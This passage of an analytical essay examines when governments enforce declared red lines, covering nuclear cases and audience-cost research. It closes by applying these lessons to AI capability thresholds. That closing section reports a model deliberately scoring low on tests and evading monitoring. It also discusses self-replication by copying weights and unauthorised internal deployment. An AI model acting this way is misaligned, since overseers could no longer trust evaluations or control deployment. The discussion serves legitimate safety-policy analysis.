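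*Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975) advised Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in November that South Korea seemed to think the United States was bluffing. It recommended warning South Korea that buying the reprocessing plant would lose it $249 million in American credits for its second nuclear power station and could damage future nuclear cooperation. Habib and Lord ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts or threatening the military alliance. The threat over the credits was credible because congressional committees had already said they would probably refuse them if South Korea bought the plant. In December Sneider reportedly went further, asking whether South Korea was ready to risk its whole partnership with the United States, including on security.

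South Korea also had a way to retreat. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, by Lodal and Elliott, describes an offer to support its participation in a regional plant shared by several countries. Habib and Lord kept a five-year moratorium in reserve so that Park could back down without losing face. Sneider thought this mattered, and argued in *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, a January 1976 cable published by the Wilson Center, that Washington could discourage the programme without a "humiliating loss of face and prestige" for Park.

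Park gave way in stages. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* describes how South Korea delayed its decision in January 1976 while it bargained for compensation. According to a CIA report reviewed by Hayes and Moon in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, the French talks ended that month and the weapons project was suspended in December. The United States therefore stopped the plant within five months of the first refusal but needed more than a year to stop the project. Yoon (2008), in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*, reported from South Korea's own diplomatic papers that Park dropped his plan because of strong American opposition.

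The case also nearly meets the surprise test. Park had agreed terms with France before India's 1974 nuclear test made suppliers more cautious, and his science minister "expressed surprise" when Sneider asked him to cancel. But Park had kept the weapons project secret, so he probably expected some objection. The pressure also did not remove his motive for seeking nuclear weapons. Kissinger's staff had warned that South Korea wanted long-term nuclear guarantees that the United States could not give.

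### Taiwan's promises

Taiwan gave in faster than South Korea but broke its promise. In 1973 the United States learned that Taiwan had approached French and Belgian companies about a reprocessing plant. The Taipei Times (2007), citing declassified papers, reported that an American team went to Taiwan to warn that buying one would undermine cooperation. Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons, power reactors and reactor fuel. After another American protest in the summer of 1976, it promised that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing" (National Security Archive, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*).

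Early in 1977 American and IAEA inspectors found reasons to doubt that promise. Washington made Taiwan temporarily shut down a research reactor and demanded tighter limits on its nuclear work. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Washington still had to send him another protest in September 1978 (State Department, *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit*, 1978). The Carnegie Endowment (2007) describes three years of such pressure as an "incomplete success". The American embassy concluded in 1978 that Taiwan was keeping its weapons option open, according to the National Security Archive.

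The embassy's suspicion proved justified. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence of renewed weapons work. Washington demanded that Taiwan close the research reactor for good and dismantle a secret plant for separating plutonium. Taiwan agreed by late March.

Taiwan had lost its American defence treaty by then, but it still needed American arms and fuel. The main difference from the 1970s was that Washington had a witness from inside the programme and demanded that Taiwan close the facilities instead of making another promise. Chance may have helped too. Chiang, now president, died a few days after Chang left, and his successor was less committed to the programme.

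### Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria

Israel had no loans or fuel to withhold from its enemies. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Prime Minister Menachem Begin then announced that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. Israel had pressed France to stop the project, and Israeli agents had probably sabotaged reactor parts in a French warehouse in 1979. But Israel had not publicly told Iraq which step would bring an attack.

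Schelling distinguished coercion, which works by changing the target's mind, from brute force, which takes or destroys something. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor was brute force, so it did not depend on Saddam Hussein believing a threat or agreeing to anything. But Israel had a deadline, because bombing the reactor after Iraq had loaded the fuel could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

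The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and the United States briefly held back deliveries of fighter aircraft. Many later credited the strike with keeping Iraq from getting a bomb before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged this account in 2011, using Iraqi sources that became available after Saddam's fall. She found that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option but had no organised weapons programme before the attack. Osirak was also poorly suited to making plutonium while French technicians and IAEA inspectors were there.

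After the strike, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention and put him to work on a secret programme. Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, which it could do in hidden buildings without buying a reactor. By one often-quoted estimate, the nuclear workforce grew from about 400 to 7,000. In 1990 the IAEA's head of safeguards called Iraq's cooperation "exemplary", and inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

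Braut-Hegghammer judged the effects mixed, because the strike also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder route. Iraq wasted a lot of money and still had no weapon in 1991, although it was close to being able to build one. Without the strike, Saddam might still have started a weapons programme, with a working reactor to help him. But the strike increased his determination and moved the work from a site that inspectors visited to sites they didn't know about.

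In March 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. They showed a nearly finished reactor resembling North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israel asked President Bush to bomb it, but he preferred diplomacy, partly because the CIA had found no plant for turning the reactor's fuel into a weapon. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on the night of 5 September.

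Israel issued no public threat before it struck Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, and it did not admit to the attack until 2018. Its silence let President Assad deny that he had lost a reactor, so he was under less pressure to retaliate. Syria cleared the ruins and is not known to have started another reactor. It had relied on North Korean help and had fewer nuclear specialists than Iraq, and civil war broke out less than four years after the strike. Islamic State later captured the area around al-Kibar, which makes the strike easier to defend in hindsight.

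### Conditions for enforcement

The table compares these cases with others from Syria, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan. "Consent" means the agreement the declarer needed, legally or in practice, before responding.

| Case | Enforced? | Target's dependence on declarer | Cost of acting | Time left | Detection | Consent | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, missiles, 1962 | Yes | None | Risk of nuclear war | Days | Certain | President | Yes |
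| South Korea, 1975–76 | Yes | High | Low | Years | Certain | President, with French and Canadian help | Yes |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 | Partly | High | Low | Years | Fair | President | Yes |
| Iraq, reactor, 1981 | Yes | None | Moderate | Weeks or months | Certain | Israeli cabinet | No |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Yes | High | Low | Probably a year or more | Certain | President | Yes |
| North Korea, 1994 | Yes | Low | Risk of a major war | Weeks or months | Certain | President and South Korea | Yes |
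| Syria, reactor, 2007 | Yes | None | Moderate | Weeks or months | Nearly certain | Israeli cabinet | No |
| Pakistan, 1981–89 | No | High | High, because of Afghanistan | Years | Good | President | Yes |
| North Korea, 2003 | No | Low | Risk of a major war | Weeks | Good | President and South Korea | No |
| Syria, gas, 2013 | Partly | None | Moderate | None | Doubtful, then good | President, then Congress | Only in September |
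| Iran, uranium caps, 2019–21 | No | Low | Loss of the nuclear deal | Months | Certain | One European government | Disputed |
| North Korea, launches, 2022 | No | Low | Low | None | Certain | Security Council | On paper |

Good detection seems necessary for enforcement, since no declarer in the table fully enforced a line on doubtful evidence. But it doesn't guarantee full enforcement, even when inspectors can measure uranium to the kilogram, as in Iran, or everyone can see the missiles, as in North Korea.

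Dependence helps enforcement only if it is one-sided. Pakistan needed American aid at least as much as South Korea needed American credits, but the United States also needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. In 1975 it needed nothing comparable from South Korea. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018) makes the related argument that theories of why states get the bomb should pay more attention to the target's ability to withstand pressure. It also concludes that outside governments should act early and offer inducements.

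The risk of acting only partly explains which thresholds were enforced. The United States took its greatest risks over Cuba in 1962 and North Korea in 1994, and it got results both times. In both cases it was trying to remove or prevent something that could threaten it or an ally for decades, and it combined its threat with an offer.

That combination appears in every case where the target itself gave way, including Assad's surrender of his declared chemicals. The strikes on reactors needed no offer because they didn't depend on the target's decision. An offer isn't sufficient either, since Pakistan could keep its aid without showing real restraint.

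When one leader or government could decide alone, action was possible but not guaranteed. Reagan could have cut off Pakistan's aid, and any one of the three European governments could have started snapback against Iran in 2019. When a response needed the agreement of governments with opposing interests, as in the Security Council in 2022, one refusal could stop it.

Twelve cases are too few to show which of these conditions matter most. Even if each of the six conditions were simply present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table could cover at most twelve. The cases are not independent, since three involve North Korea and two involve Taiwan. Anyone rating them also knows how they ended, and may judge a response easy because a government went through with it. The table also leaves out the lines that nobody crossed. It is better evidence against simple rules, such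 as "a clear line is enough" or "governments never take large risks", than for any particular formula.

### The size of a breach and who commits it

Treaty members also have to respond to breaches when nobody has declared a red line. A 2022 comparison of violations of the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties found that the response depended on how large the breach was and who had committed it. Governments tended to follow the treaty's procedure for large breaches, but handled small ones through consultation, whatever the text prescribed. Permanent members of the Security Council and their allies were practically immune from punishment.

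In 2004, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. The IAEA Board expressed serious concern but did not declare South Korea in breach or report it to the Security Council. The Board may have been lenient because the amounts were tiny and South Korea cooperated, or because South Korea was an American ally.

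The United States, Russia and Libya all missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. The other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention imposed no penalty and let them continue under new timetables, with regular reports. Power alone doesn't explain this leniency, because Libya was neither a permanent member of the UN Security Council nor a close ally of one. All three were openly destroying their weapons, and a penalty would have done little to speed them up.

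The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that enforcement can depend on who the offender is. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and violated a treaty the Soviet Union had helped create. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, but the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, never imposed a penalty.

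Iraq's secret enrichment programme was also a large breach, and the IAEA followed its rules in response. In July 1991 its Board found Iraq non-compliant and reported it to the Security Council, which already had inspectors in the country to dismantle the programme. But Iraq had just lost a war to a coalition that included three of the Council's permanent members, and it had no ally on the Council willing to use a veto.

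## Why declarers hold back, and whether it weakens later threats

Few targets are as easy to punish as Iraq was in 1991. Most declarers face a harder choice when a target crosses their line, and a simple model describes it. The declarer acts if:

harm from acting < harm it can still prevent + value of being believed next time

A declarer that responds to a crossed line can lose lives, money and trade, and it risks retaliation. A response can't bring back the victims of a gas attack or undo a nuclear test, so it often prevents much less harm than the declarer hoped to prevent when it drew the line. The declarer benefits from being believed next time, because this target, and perhaps others, may then decide not to cross later lines.

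### A threat worth making and not worth keeping

In the case of the president whose neighbour is filling a reservoir, suppose that water above 100 metres will do her country 60 units of harm, mostly to this year's harvest, and that cutting off the neighbour's electricity will do her country 30 units of harm. If she cuts it off after the water passes 100 metres, the neighbour will drain the reservoir in time to prevent only 20 of the 60 units. If she makes no threat, the neighbour will certainly fill the reservoir, but a threat it believes has a 70 percent chance of stopping it.

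| Her plan | Average harm to her country |
|---|---|
| Make no threat | 60 |
| Make a threat the neighbour believes, and carry it out if it fails | 21 |
| Make a threat the neighbour sees through, and do nothing | 60 |

Before the crossing, the threat is well worth making, even if she has to carry it out when it fails. It fails three times in ten, and her country then suffers 60 − 20 + 30 = 70 units of harm, so the average harm is 21 units. But once the water has reached 101 metres, the threat can no longer prevent the crossing. Her country would suffer 70 units of harm if she responded and 60 if she didn't, so she does nothing.

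Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan in advance includes a step that is no longer the best choice when the time comes to take it. The president's best choice changes even though she has learned nothing new about the dam and is no less brave. Her neighbour can foresee this, and if it does, the threat won't deter it. She would be better off if something obliged her to respond, and Congress tried to oblige American presidents to do so with automatic penalties.

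In this example a response does 10 more units of harm than it prevents, so the president will act only if being believed next time is worth more than 10 units to her. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, described a similar problem in American warnings to Russia shortly before it invaded Ukraine. If an adversary ignores a red line, the United States must follow through or look unreliable. They advised Washington against imposing sanctions early, because Russia had more reason to hold back if the full penalty still depended on what it did.

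### Ways of not acting

A leader who decides not to respond still wants people to believe the next threat. Admitting that the target crossed the line and went unpunished could make that threat less believable. The model therefore predicts that leaders will look for a reason why the current threat doesn't apply yet, or for a response small enough that they are willing to carry it out.

| What the declarer does | Examples |
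|---|---|
| Doubts the evidence | The White House asked for corroborated facts about sarin in Syria in April 2013 |
| Redefines the threshold | South Korea's president said in 2017 that the North's missile would cross the line only when complete and armed with a nuclear warhead |
| Moves the threshold | The Bush administration turned in 2003 from stopping North Korea's plutonium production to stopping its export |
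| Passes the decision on | Obama asked Congress to approve a strike on Syria; three European governments sent Iran's breaches to a dispute procedure in 2020 |
| Makes a token response | Bush sent bombers to Guam after North Korea had moved its fuel rods |

Pakistan's case combined several of these, since Reagan kept aid flowing by certifying only that Pakistan did not yet possess a bomb.

*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) lists further excuses from an older study of crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing. A leader can say that the other side's concessions elsewhere have made a response unnecessary, or promise to respond later by indirect means. Snyder and Diesing also found that leaders prepare these ways out early. In the twentieth-century crises they studied, no leader had used a threat to commit himself to fight when he was not already committed. Most threats left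 the time, place or kind of response open.

Some of the reasons for holding back are genuine. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua when it learned that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. Obama's officials also had good grounds for caution about the evidence of sarin use in Syria. But once the target has crossed the line, outsiders can rarely tell an honest doubt from an excuse. If a declarer wants people to believe its doubts, it should say beforehand what evidence it will accept and who will judge it.

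### Do voters punish empty threats?

The president might still cut off the electricity if backing down would ruin her politically at home. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) builds a theory on this audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers for making a threat and not carrying it out. In the model, two leaders confront each other in public, and at each moment either can attack, back down or escalate. The longer the confrontation lasts, the more damage a leader suffers by backing down.

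The harm a leader suffers by backing down from a public threat can make the threat more believable in two ways. A leader who was bluffing would hesitate to risk that harm, so a public threat is evidence that she means it. The threat can also commit a leader who didn't care enough to fight at the start. If backing down would do the president 15 units of harm and responding would do her 10, she would respond. A neighbour who knows this keeps the water low, so she never has to. But both leaders may commit themselves this way before either finds out how determined the other is, and then they fight.

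Fearon concluded from the model that military strength everyone can see has no direct effect once a crisis begins, because both sides have already taken it into account. He also concluded that democracies should back down less often than dictatorships, because democratic leaders face stronger audiences at home.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) tested whether voters punish empty threats. This is hard to observe in real crises because a leader who expects punishment will avoid bluffing, so Tomz gave more than a thousand American adults a story about one country invading another. In one version the president stayed out, and in another he threatened to push the invaders back with American troops but didn't send them. The invader won either way, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat. The penalty grew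 as the president escalated further before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active people.

That is good evidence that some voters dislike empty threats, but it doesn't show that the dislike is strong enough to change what a president does. Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had not compared the penalty for backing down with the political damage from going to war. A president may choose to lose some support over a broken threat rather than lose more over an unpopular war. Snyder and Borghard add that a survey tells people directly about the broken threat, which they might hardly notice in the news.

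Leaders also seem able to reduce the penalty for backing down by giving a good excuse. In experiments Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz published in 2009, the penalty shrank sharply when the president said that new information had made it wise to back down. William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis found a possible reason, described in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*. Voters in their study cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about how well he protected the country's reputation. A leader who can present a retreat as good judgement may therefore face very little penalty.

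Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, choosing the cases where the theory was most likely to hold, and found hardly any. The Suez crisis is their clearest example. On 30 October 1956 Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel twelve hours to pull their forces back from the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised that summer. Egypt refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, and troops landed at the northern end of the canal. A week after the ultimatum, the two governments stopped because the United States had threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

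Under Fearon's theory, voters should have punished the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, for backing down. But in September, 49 percent of those polled opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 percent supported one. After the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Eden had handled the crisis. He resigned in January because of his health, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. The Labour opposition attacked him for using force at all, while the few Conservatives who attacked him for stopping had wanted a tougher policy from the start.

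President Carter suffered politically over the American diplomats held hostage in Iran. His approval rating rose from 32 percent to 61 percent in the first weeks of the crisis, but 58 percent of Americans wanted stronger action by January 1980. Carter didn't threaten military action to free the hostages until April, so voters had turned against his policy before they could punish him for an empty threat.

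Neither case is conclusive. Eden and his French allies did use force before they stopped, so British voters may not have seen the ultimatum as a bluff, although Snyder and Borghard argue that a half-hearted attack should have made the embarrassment worse. The theory's defenders also reply that the leaders most afraid of punishment never bluff, so historians can't observe the punishment. The same difficulty arises in counting red lines that nobody crossed. Snyder and Borghard answer that some leaders do get caught, and that a penalty nobody ever risks can't prove anyone's determination.

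The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from about a dozen crises between great powers. According to *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of course notes, he chose crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He argued that audience costs work only if the adversary understands that the democratic leader would find it hard to back down. President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on television, which made a retreat politically dangerous, but Trachtenberg found that Khrushchev had paid little attention to American domestic politics. Slantchev (2012), in *Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, objected that several of these cases did not test the theory because both sides had already ruled out force.

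Takei, Moon and Imada tested Trachtenberg's condition directly in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026). In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader who objected to a US military base in a neighbouring country. Some read that the leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while others read that he made no threat. The Americans expected the leader's approval among his own people to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after no threat. They expected almost the same drop in a dictatorship as in a democracy, and found threats from both about equally believable.

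The study shows that people can recognise another country's audience costs when asked about them in a survey. It doesn't show that a leader in a crisis thinks about them unprompted. Its results also count against Fearon's claim that democracies have an advantage.

In Syria in 2013, audience costs (the domestic penalties for backing down from a threat) seem to have been weaker than the political risk of acting. Too few members of Congress would vote for a strike. The threat of punishment at home gives a president in that position little reason to act, so any strong reason has to come from what other governments will think.

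### Do other governments remember?

Two books made many scholars doubt that other governments draw lessons from a retreat. In 1996 Jonathan Mercer argued from psychology that people attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. On this theory, a country can gain a reputation for toughness among its enemies by standing firm, but it doesn't gain one for weakness by backing down. Its enemies conclude that the situation forced it to retreat, so they don't expect it to back down next time.

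Daryl Press studied how governments judged threats in the crises of the 1930s and the Cold War. He found no sign that German leaders before the Second World War, or American officials later, relied on an opponent's record of backing down. They considered how strong the opponent was at the time and how much it cared about the dispute. In a passage quoted in *Fighting for Credibility*, Press concluded that the "blood and wealth" spent on keeping up a country's record are wasted.

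Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in *What American Credibility Myth?*, published by War on the Rocks, that the sceptics were wrong to look for reputation in the records of crises. Governments can't observe how much another country cares about something, so they estimate it partly from what that country did before. They have already made this estimate by the time a crisis starts, so the records may mention only the other side's "interests", even though its past actions helped shape the estimate.

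Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 fits this account. Its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned beforehand that Britain had negotiated over its colonies ever since Suez and would not fight for this one. After the invasion, Argentine officials said only that Britain didn't value the islands enough to go to war. A historian who read only these later statements would find no evidence that Britain's past mattered. Costa Méndez was wrong, since Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands. A reputation can influence an opponent even if it doesn't accurately predict what a country will do.

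Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the idea on records of 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from verbal threats to war. They gave a country a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, reduced the effect to zero over ten years, and then looked at which countries faced new challenges.

| What they compared | Change in the risk of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| A country that yielded last year with one that hadn't for ten years | More than doubled |
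| The same, counting only challengers that had not been in the earlier dispute | About 60 percent higher |
| The same, for countries that yielded over territory and new disputes over territory | More than 15 times higher |
| Yielding over something else, and new disputes over territory | A much smaller rise, possibly due to chance |

The doubling held after accounting for military strength, alliances, distance, form of government and the country's number of recent disputes. Replacing the leader who had yielded made no clear difference.

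These findings are correlations, so a country may attract challenges because of some weakness the data don't capture. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo made this less likely by also comparing each pair of countries with itself over time, but they couldn't rule it out. The increase in risk may also be small in absolute terms. If a particular rival has a 1 percent chance of starting a dispute in a given year, a recent retreat doubles it to about 2 percent. Avoiding that increase may not justify a war, but it could justify a modest response.

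Experiments also suggest that backing down encourages later challenges. In a game run by Tingley and Walter, players deciding whether to challenge a defender were significantly more likely to do so if they had seen the defender back down. But these players had little else to judge the defender by, whereas governments have embassies, spies and long experience of each other.

*Fighting for Credibility*, by Frank Harvey and John Mitton, examines American threats against weaker states. They think these cases resemble Syria more closely than the ones Press and Mercer used. In late 1998 the American envoy Richard Holbrooke warned the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, of massive bombing if he rejected an American proposal on Kosovo. Milosevic replied that he was sure the bombing would be "very polite". Harvey and Mitton trace his confidence to the limited air strikes he had seen in Bosnia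 and Iraq. They also argue that Saddam Hussein expected another air campaign in 2003, or at most an invasion that stopped short of Baghdad, because that was what the United States had done before.

They think the same process worked in Washington's favour in 2013. The United States had few interests at stake in Syria, so by the sceptics' reasoning its threat should have failed. But Assad and Putin had seen the bombing of Kosovo go on for 78 days and could not be sure that an "unbelievably small" strike would stay small.

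The argument may explain too much. It attributes both Milosevic's defiance and Assad's caution to America's record in Bosnia, depending on which part of the record each had in mind. Harvey and Mitton acknowledge that a theory with several ingredients can fit any outcome unless their weights are fixed in advance. The Iraqi case is also disputed. A reply in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that Saddam did believe the United States would act in 2003 and chose to resist anyway. If so, a better American reputation would not have changed his decision.

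Press and Mercer showed that governments don't simply expect an opponent to repeat what it did in the last crisis. Later evidence suggests that they still learn from past conduct, most of all when the same parties face the same kind of issue again. If the president expects to argue with her neighbour over the reservoir every spring, being believed next time could easily be worth more than 10 units to her. A quarrel with a distant country over fishing rights should weigh much less in her decision.

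### Did the retreat over Syria encourage Russia in Ukraine?

Russia seized Crimea within six months of Obama's decision to call off the strike on Syria, and American politicians quickly connected the two. Senator John McCain told CNN that Putin had seen what happened "when the red line turned pink" and felt emboldened, as quoted in Reason's *Russia Didn't Invade Ukraine Because of US 'Weakness'*. In The New York Sun's *Ukraine War Began With American Weakness on Syria*, the former Soviet dissident Natan Sharansky called Obama's inaction "an awful sign" and said the Ukraine war began with it. Obama denied that he had lost credibility. According to Doran (2014), in *President Obama's Message to Assad, Putin, and Khamenei*, Obama cited his threat against Syria as evidence that he was still willing to use force.

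The claim is about what Russian leaders believed, so the best evidence would be a record of them discussing Syria while they planned the move into Crimea. It would also help to have evidence that Russia had wanted to take Crimea earlier, held back because it expected an American military response, and stopped expecting one in September 2013.

The Diplomat's *Did Obama's 'Red Line' Fib Matter in the End?* (2016) reports that the journalist Julia Ioffe found no evidence that Russian officials took the episode as a green light to invade Ukraine. They seem to have weighed Russia's own interests and abilities, much as Press would expect. Her finding comes from reporting rather than research in Russian archives. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's argument is also a reason for some caution, because if Syria had lowered Moscow's estimate of American resolve in 2013, officials might not have mentioned it in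 2014.

Other evidence makes a large effect unlikely. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, four years before Obama drew his line, so it had already learned that the United States would not fight for a country on Russia's border. Duck of Minerva's *Deterrence can never fail, it can only be failed* (2023) warns against concluding that an American concession caused an invasion just because it came first. The Week's *Is Obama responsible for Russia's invasion of Ukraine?* offers nearly the opposite explanation, that Putin was reacting to what he saw as American power because he believed the United States was behind the movement that had just overthrown Ukraine's pro-Russian president.

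The statistics on reputation also give little support to McCain's argument. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, a retreat over something other than territory had no clear effect on later challenges over territory, and the Syrian dispute was over chemical weapons. Russia did watch that dispute closely, so it could have drawn some lesson from it.

The claim is even harder to extend to the invasion of 2022, because by then the United States had twice fired missiles at Syria over chemical attacks. If Russia learned from the earlier decision not to strike, it should have learned from these strikes too. The retreat may have added a little to Putin's confidence in 2014, but no known evidence suggests he would otherwise have left Crimea alone.

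### Trump's threats against Iran

In 2026 the argument turned to the Trump administration's own threats, including those against Iran. In *Trump's red lines mean nothing now*, the columnist Fareed Zakaria recalled how Trump and his allies had criticized Obama over Syria. Trump had called the episode "a disaster", and Marco Rubio, later his secretary of state, had spoken of "generational and reputational damage".

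Zakaria's own record is awkward here too, because Harvey and Mitton list him among the commentators who argued in 2013 that fighting for credibility in Syria made no sense. He and Trump's allies could defend their positions by pointing to differences between the cases, but people seem more willing to believe that a broken threat does lasting damage when a president they oppose made it.

The United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026, so Iran could hardly conclude that Trump never uses force. But his threats have been a poor guide to when he will use it. An Iranian official could read the second attack as the intervention Trump had threatened over the killing of protesters, as an attempt to destroy the nuclear programme, or as something Iran could not have prevented. Carrying out a threat makes the next one more believable only if the target can tell which of its actions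 led to the response.

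## How far the precedents fit AI triggers

A developer that stops training because of a test result acts before the model has harmed anyone. In that respect, an AI trigger resembles a limit on uranium enrichment more than a ban on poison gas. But inspectors agree on what 60 percent enrichment means, while AI developers still disagree about what their tests measure. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote its limits as its Claude models approached them. OpenAI paused some work on a model that might have crossed one of its own limits. The US government forced two Anthropic models off the market without naming a limit. All three episodes have diplomatic parallels.

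### Three proposed triggers

The table applies the four tests used earlier for nuclear lines to three triggers that companies or campaigners have proposed.

| Trigger | Arbitrary? | Imprecise? | Unverifiable? | Incomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help to a novice making biological weapons | Yes: any test score | Yes: how much help counts | Partly: only indirect tests are safe | Yes: help to experts |
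| Self-replication | No | Partly: how much a person may assist | Partly: copies can run in secret | Yes: harm without copying |
| Automated AI research | Yes: any particular speed-up | Yes: what counts as automation | Yes: outsiders can't see the work | Partly: fast progress from more chips |

Nobody can responsibly test whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with a model's help, so developers use indirect tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four sets of questions about laboratory work and compares the model's scores with those of human experts. Astra scored about 56 percent on 322 virology questions, above the threshold of 31 percent, which is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores.

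On another of the four sets, whether Astra crossed the threshold depended on how refusals were marked. The set has 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, to get an upper limit on what the model could do, the score rose to 90 percent. OpenAI used the higher figures, found Astra above the threshold on three of the four sets, and treated it as having "High" capability as a precaution. It may now retire two of the sets because recent models score too well on them for the results to be informative.

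Anthropic accepts that its models have passed the equivalent line. It judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has responded by blocking dangerous answers and tightening security, and it continues to release models. This follows its policy, which calls for safeguards at this level rather than a halt. But people who hear that a model has crossed a red line on biological weapons may expect a stronger response.

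The next line concerns new kinds of weapon, and a developer can come close to it without clearly crossing it. Anthropic revised its definition of this line on 26 May 2026, two weeks before releasing Mythos 5. It then found that Mythos 5 was still below the line, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the new wording covers only models that can replace scarce human experts, and leaves out other ways a model might help. Anthropic said the revision tracks the real danger better. That may be true, but Anthropic both chose the definition and decided whether its own model met it.

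Self-replication is easier to observe. A model replicates itself if it copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another computer and gets the copy running there. Testers can put a model in an isolated network and see how many of these steps it completes. The disagreement is over how much help it had. If an engineer rented the server and supplied the password, the developer can argue that the model did not replicate on its own.

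In its first safety policy, in September 2023, Anthropic made self-replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" that calls for more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought that the level of capability it had first chosen required the stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, has no separate threshold for self-replication. OpenAI rated Astra on three kinds of capability (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and self-improvement), but not on self-replication.

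A developer could wait to act until a model copies itself without permission, which would be much harder to dispute than a test result. But, as with a nuclear red line drawn at the first test, the capability would already exist by then, and halting training would not retrieve the copy. A model could also do harm without escaping. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models lists a lasting unauthorised deployment inside the company as a separate danger from escape.

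Anthropic treats automated AI research as especially serious because it could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. The company will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Both conditions are hard to observe. For the August report, Anthropic tested whether models could diagnose research problems its staff had already solved. It thinks a model able to replace the staff would score about 85 percent. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 percent.

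OpenAI's version uses 41 real bugs from its own experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 percent of them, but OpenAI still placed it below the "High" threshold for self-improvement. Outsiders can't easily repeat either test because the problems come from the companies' private records. A developer near the line can also attribute its progress to something other than automation. Anthropic's doubling condition applies only if automation is plausibly a large part of the cause, and a fast-growing company can point to its added staff and computing power instead.

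AI tests, unlike enrichment measurements, also have the problem that the model may deliberately do badly. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without detection in trials where testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A developer could therefore get a low score from a dangerous model and honestly believe it.

### Manheim and von Wendt on crossed lines

*Smokey, This is not ’Nam* (Manheim, 2026) argues that AI has already passed most of the red lines proposed for it. The people who proposed them had assumed that a dangerous capability would appear, everyone would notice and something would change. Manheim thinks that companies instead release the capability and people argue about definitions afterwards.

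An early proposal would have kept AI systems from acting independently online. Companies now sell agents that do this, with approval steps that users can switch off. The debate about whether models had crossed the line on self-replication soon became a debate about what should count as crossing it. Companies name chemical weapons in their limits but concentrate on biological ones. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it does this because biological threats could be more severe.

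Manheim and his readers then had the kind of argument he was describing, and did not settle whether AI had crossed the line. One reader objected that a novice would still need controlled ingredients, expensive equipment and laboratory skill, and that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $30 million on its chemical weapons plant. Manheim thought the equipment would cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

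Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post on red lines Manheim had cited, replied that past failure is a reason to do more, just as nobody concludes from a murder that criminal law is unnecessary. He argued that if there is a point beyond which people can no longer control an AI system, they need to know roughly where it is, and that the difficulty of locating it makes drawing lines more urgent. He also wanted to draw red lines as rules for developers, such as how much computing power they may use and which tests they must run, instead of waiting for an alarming event.

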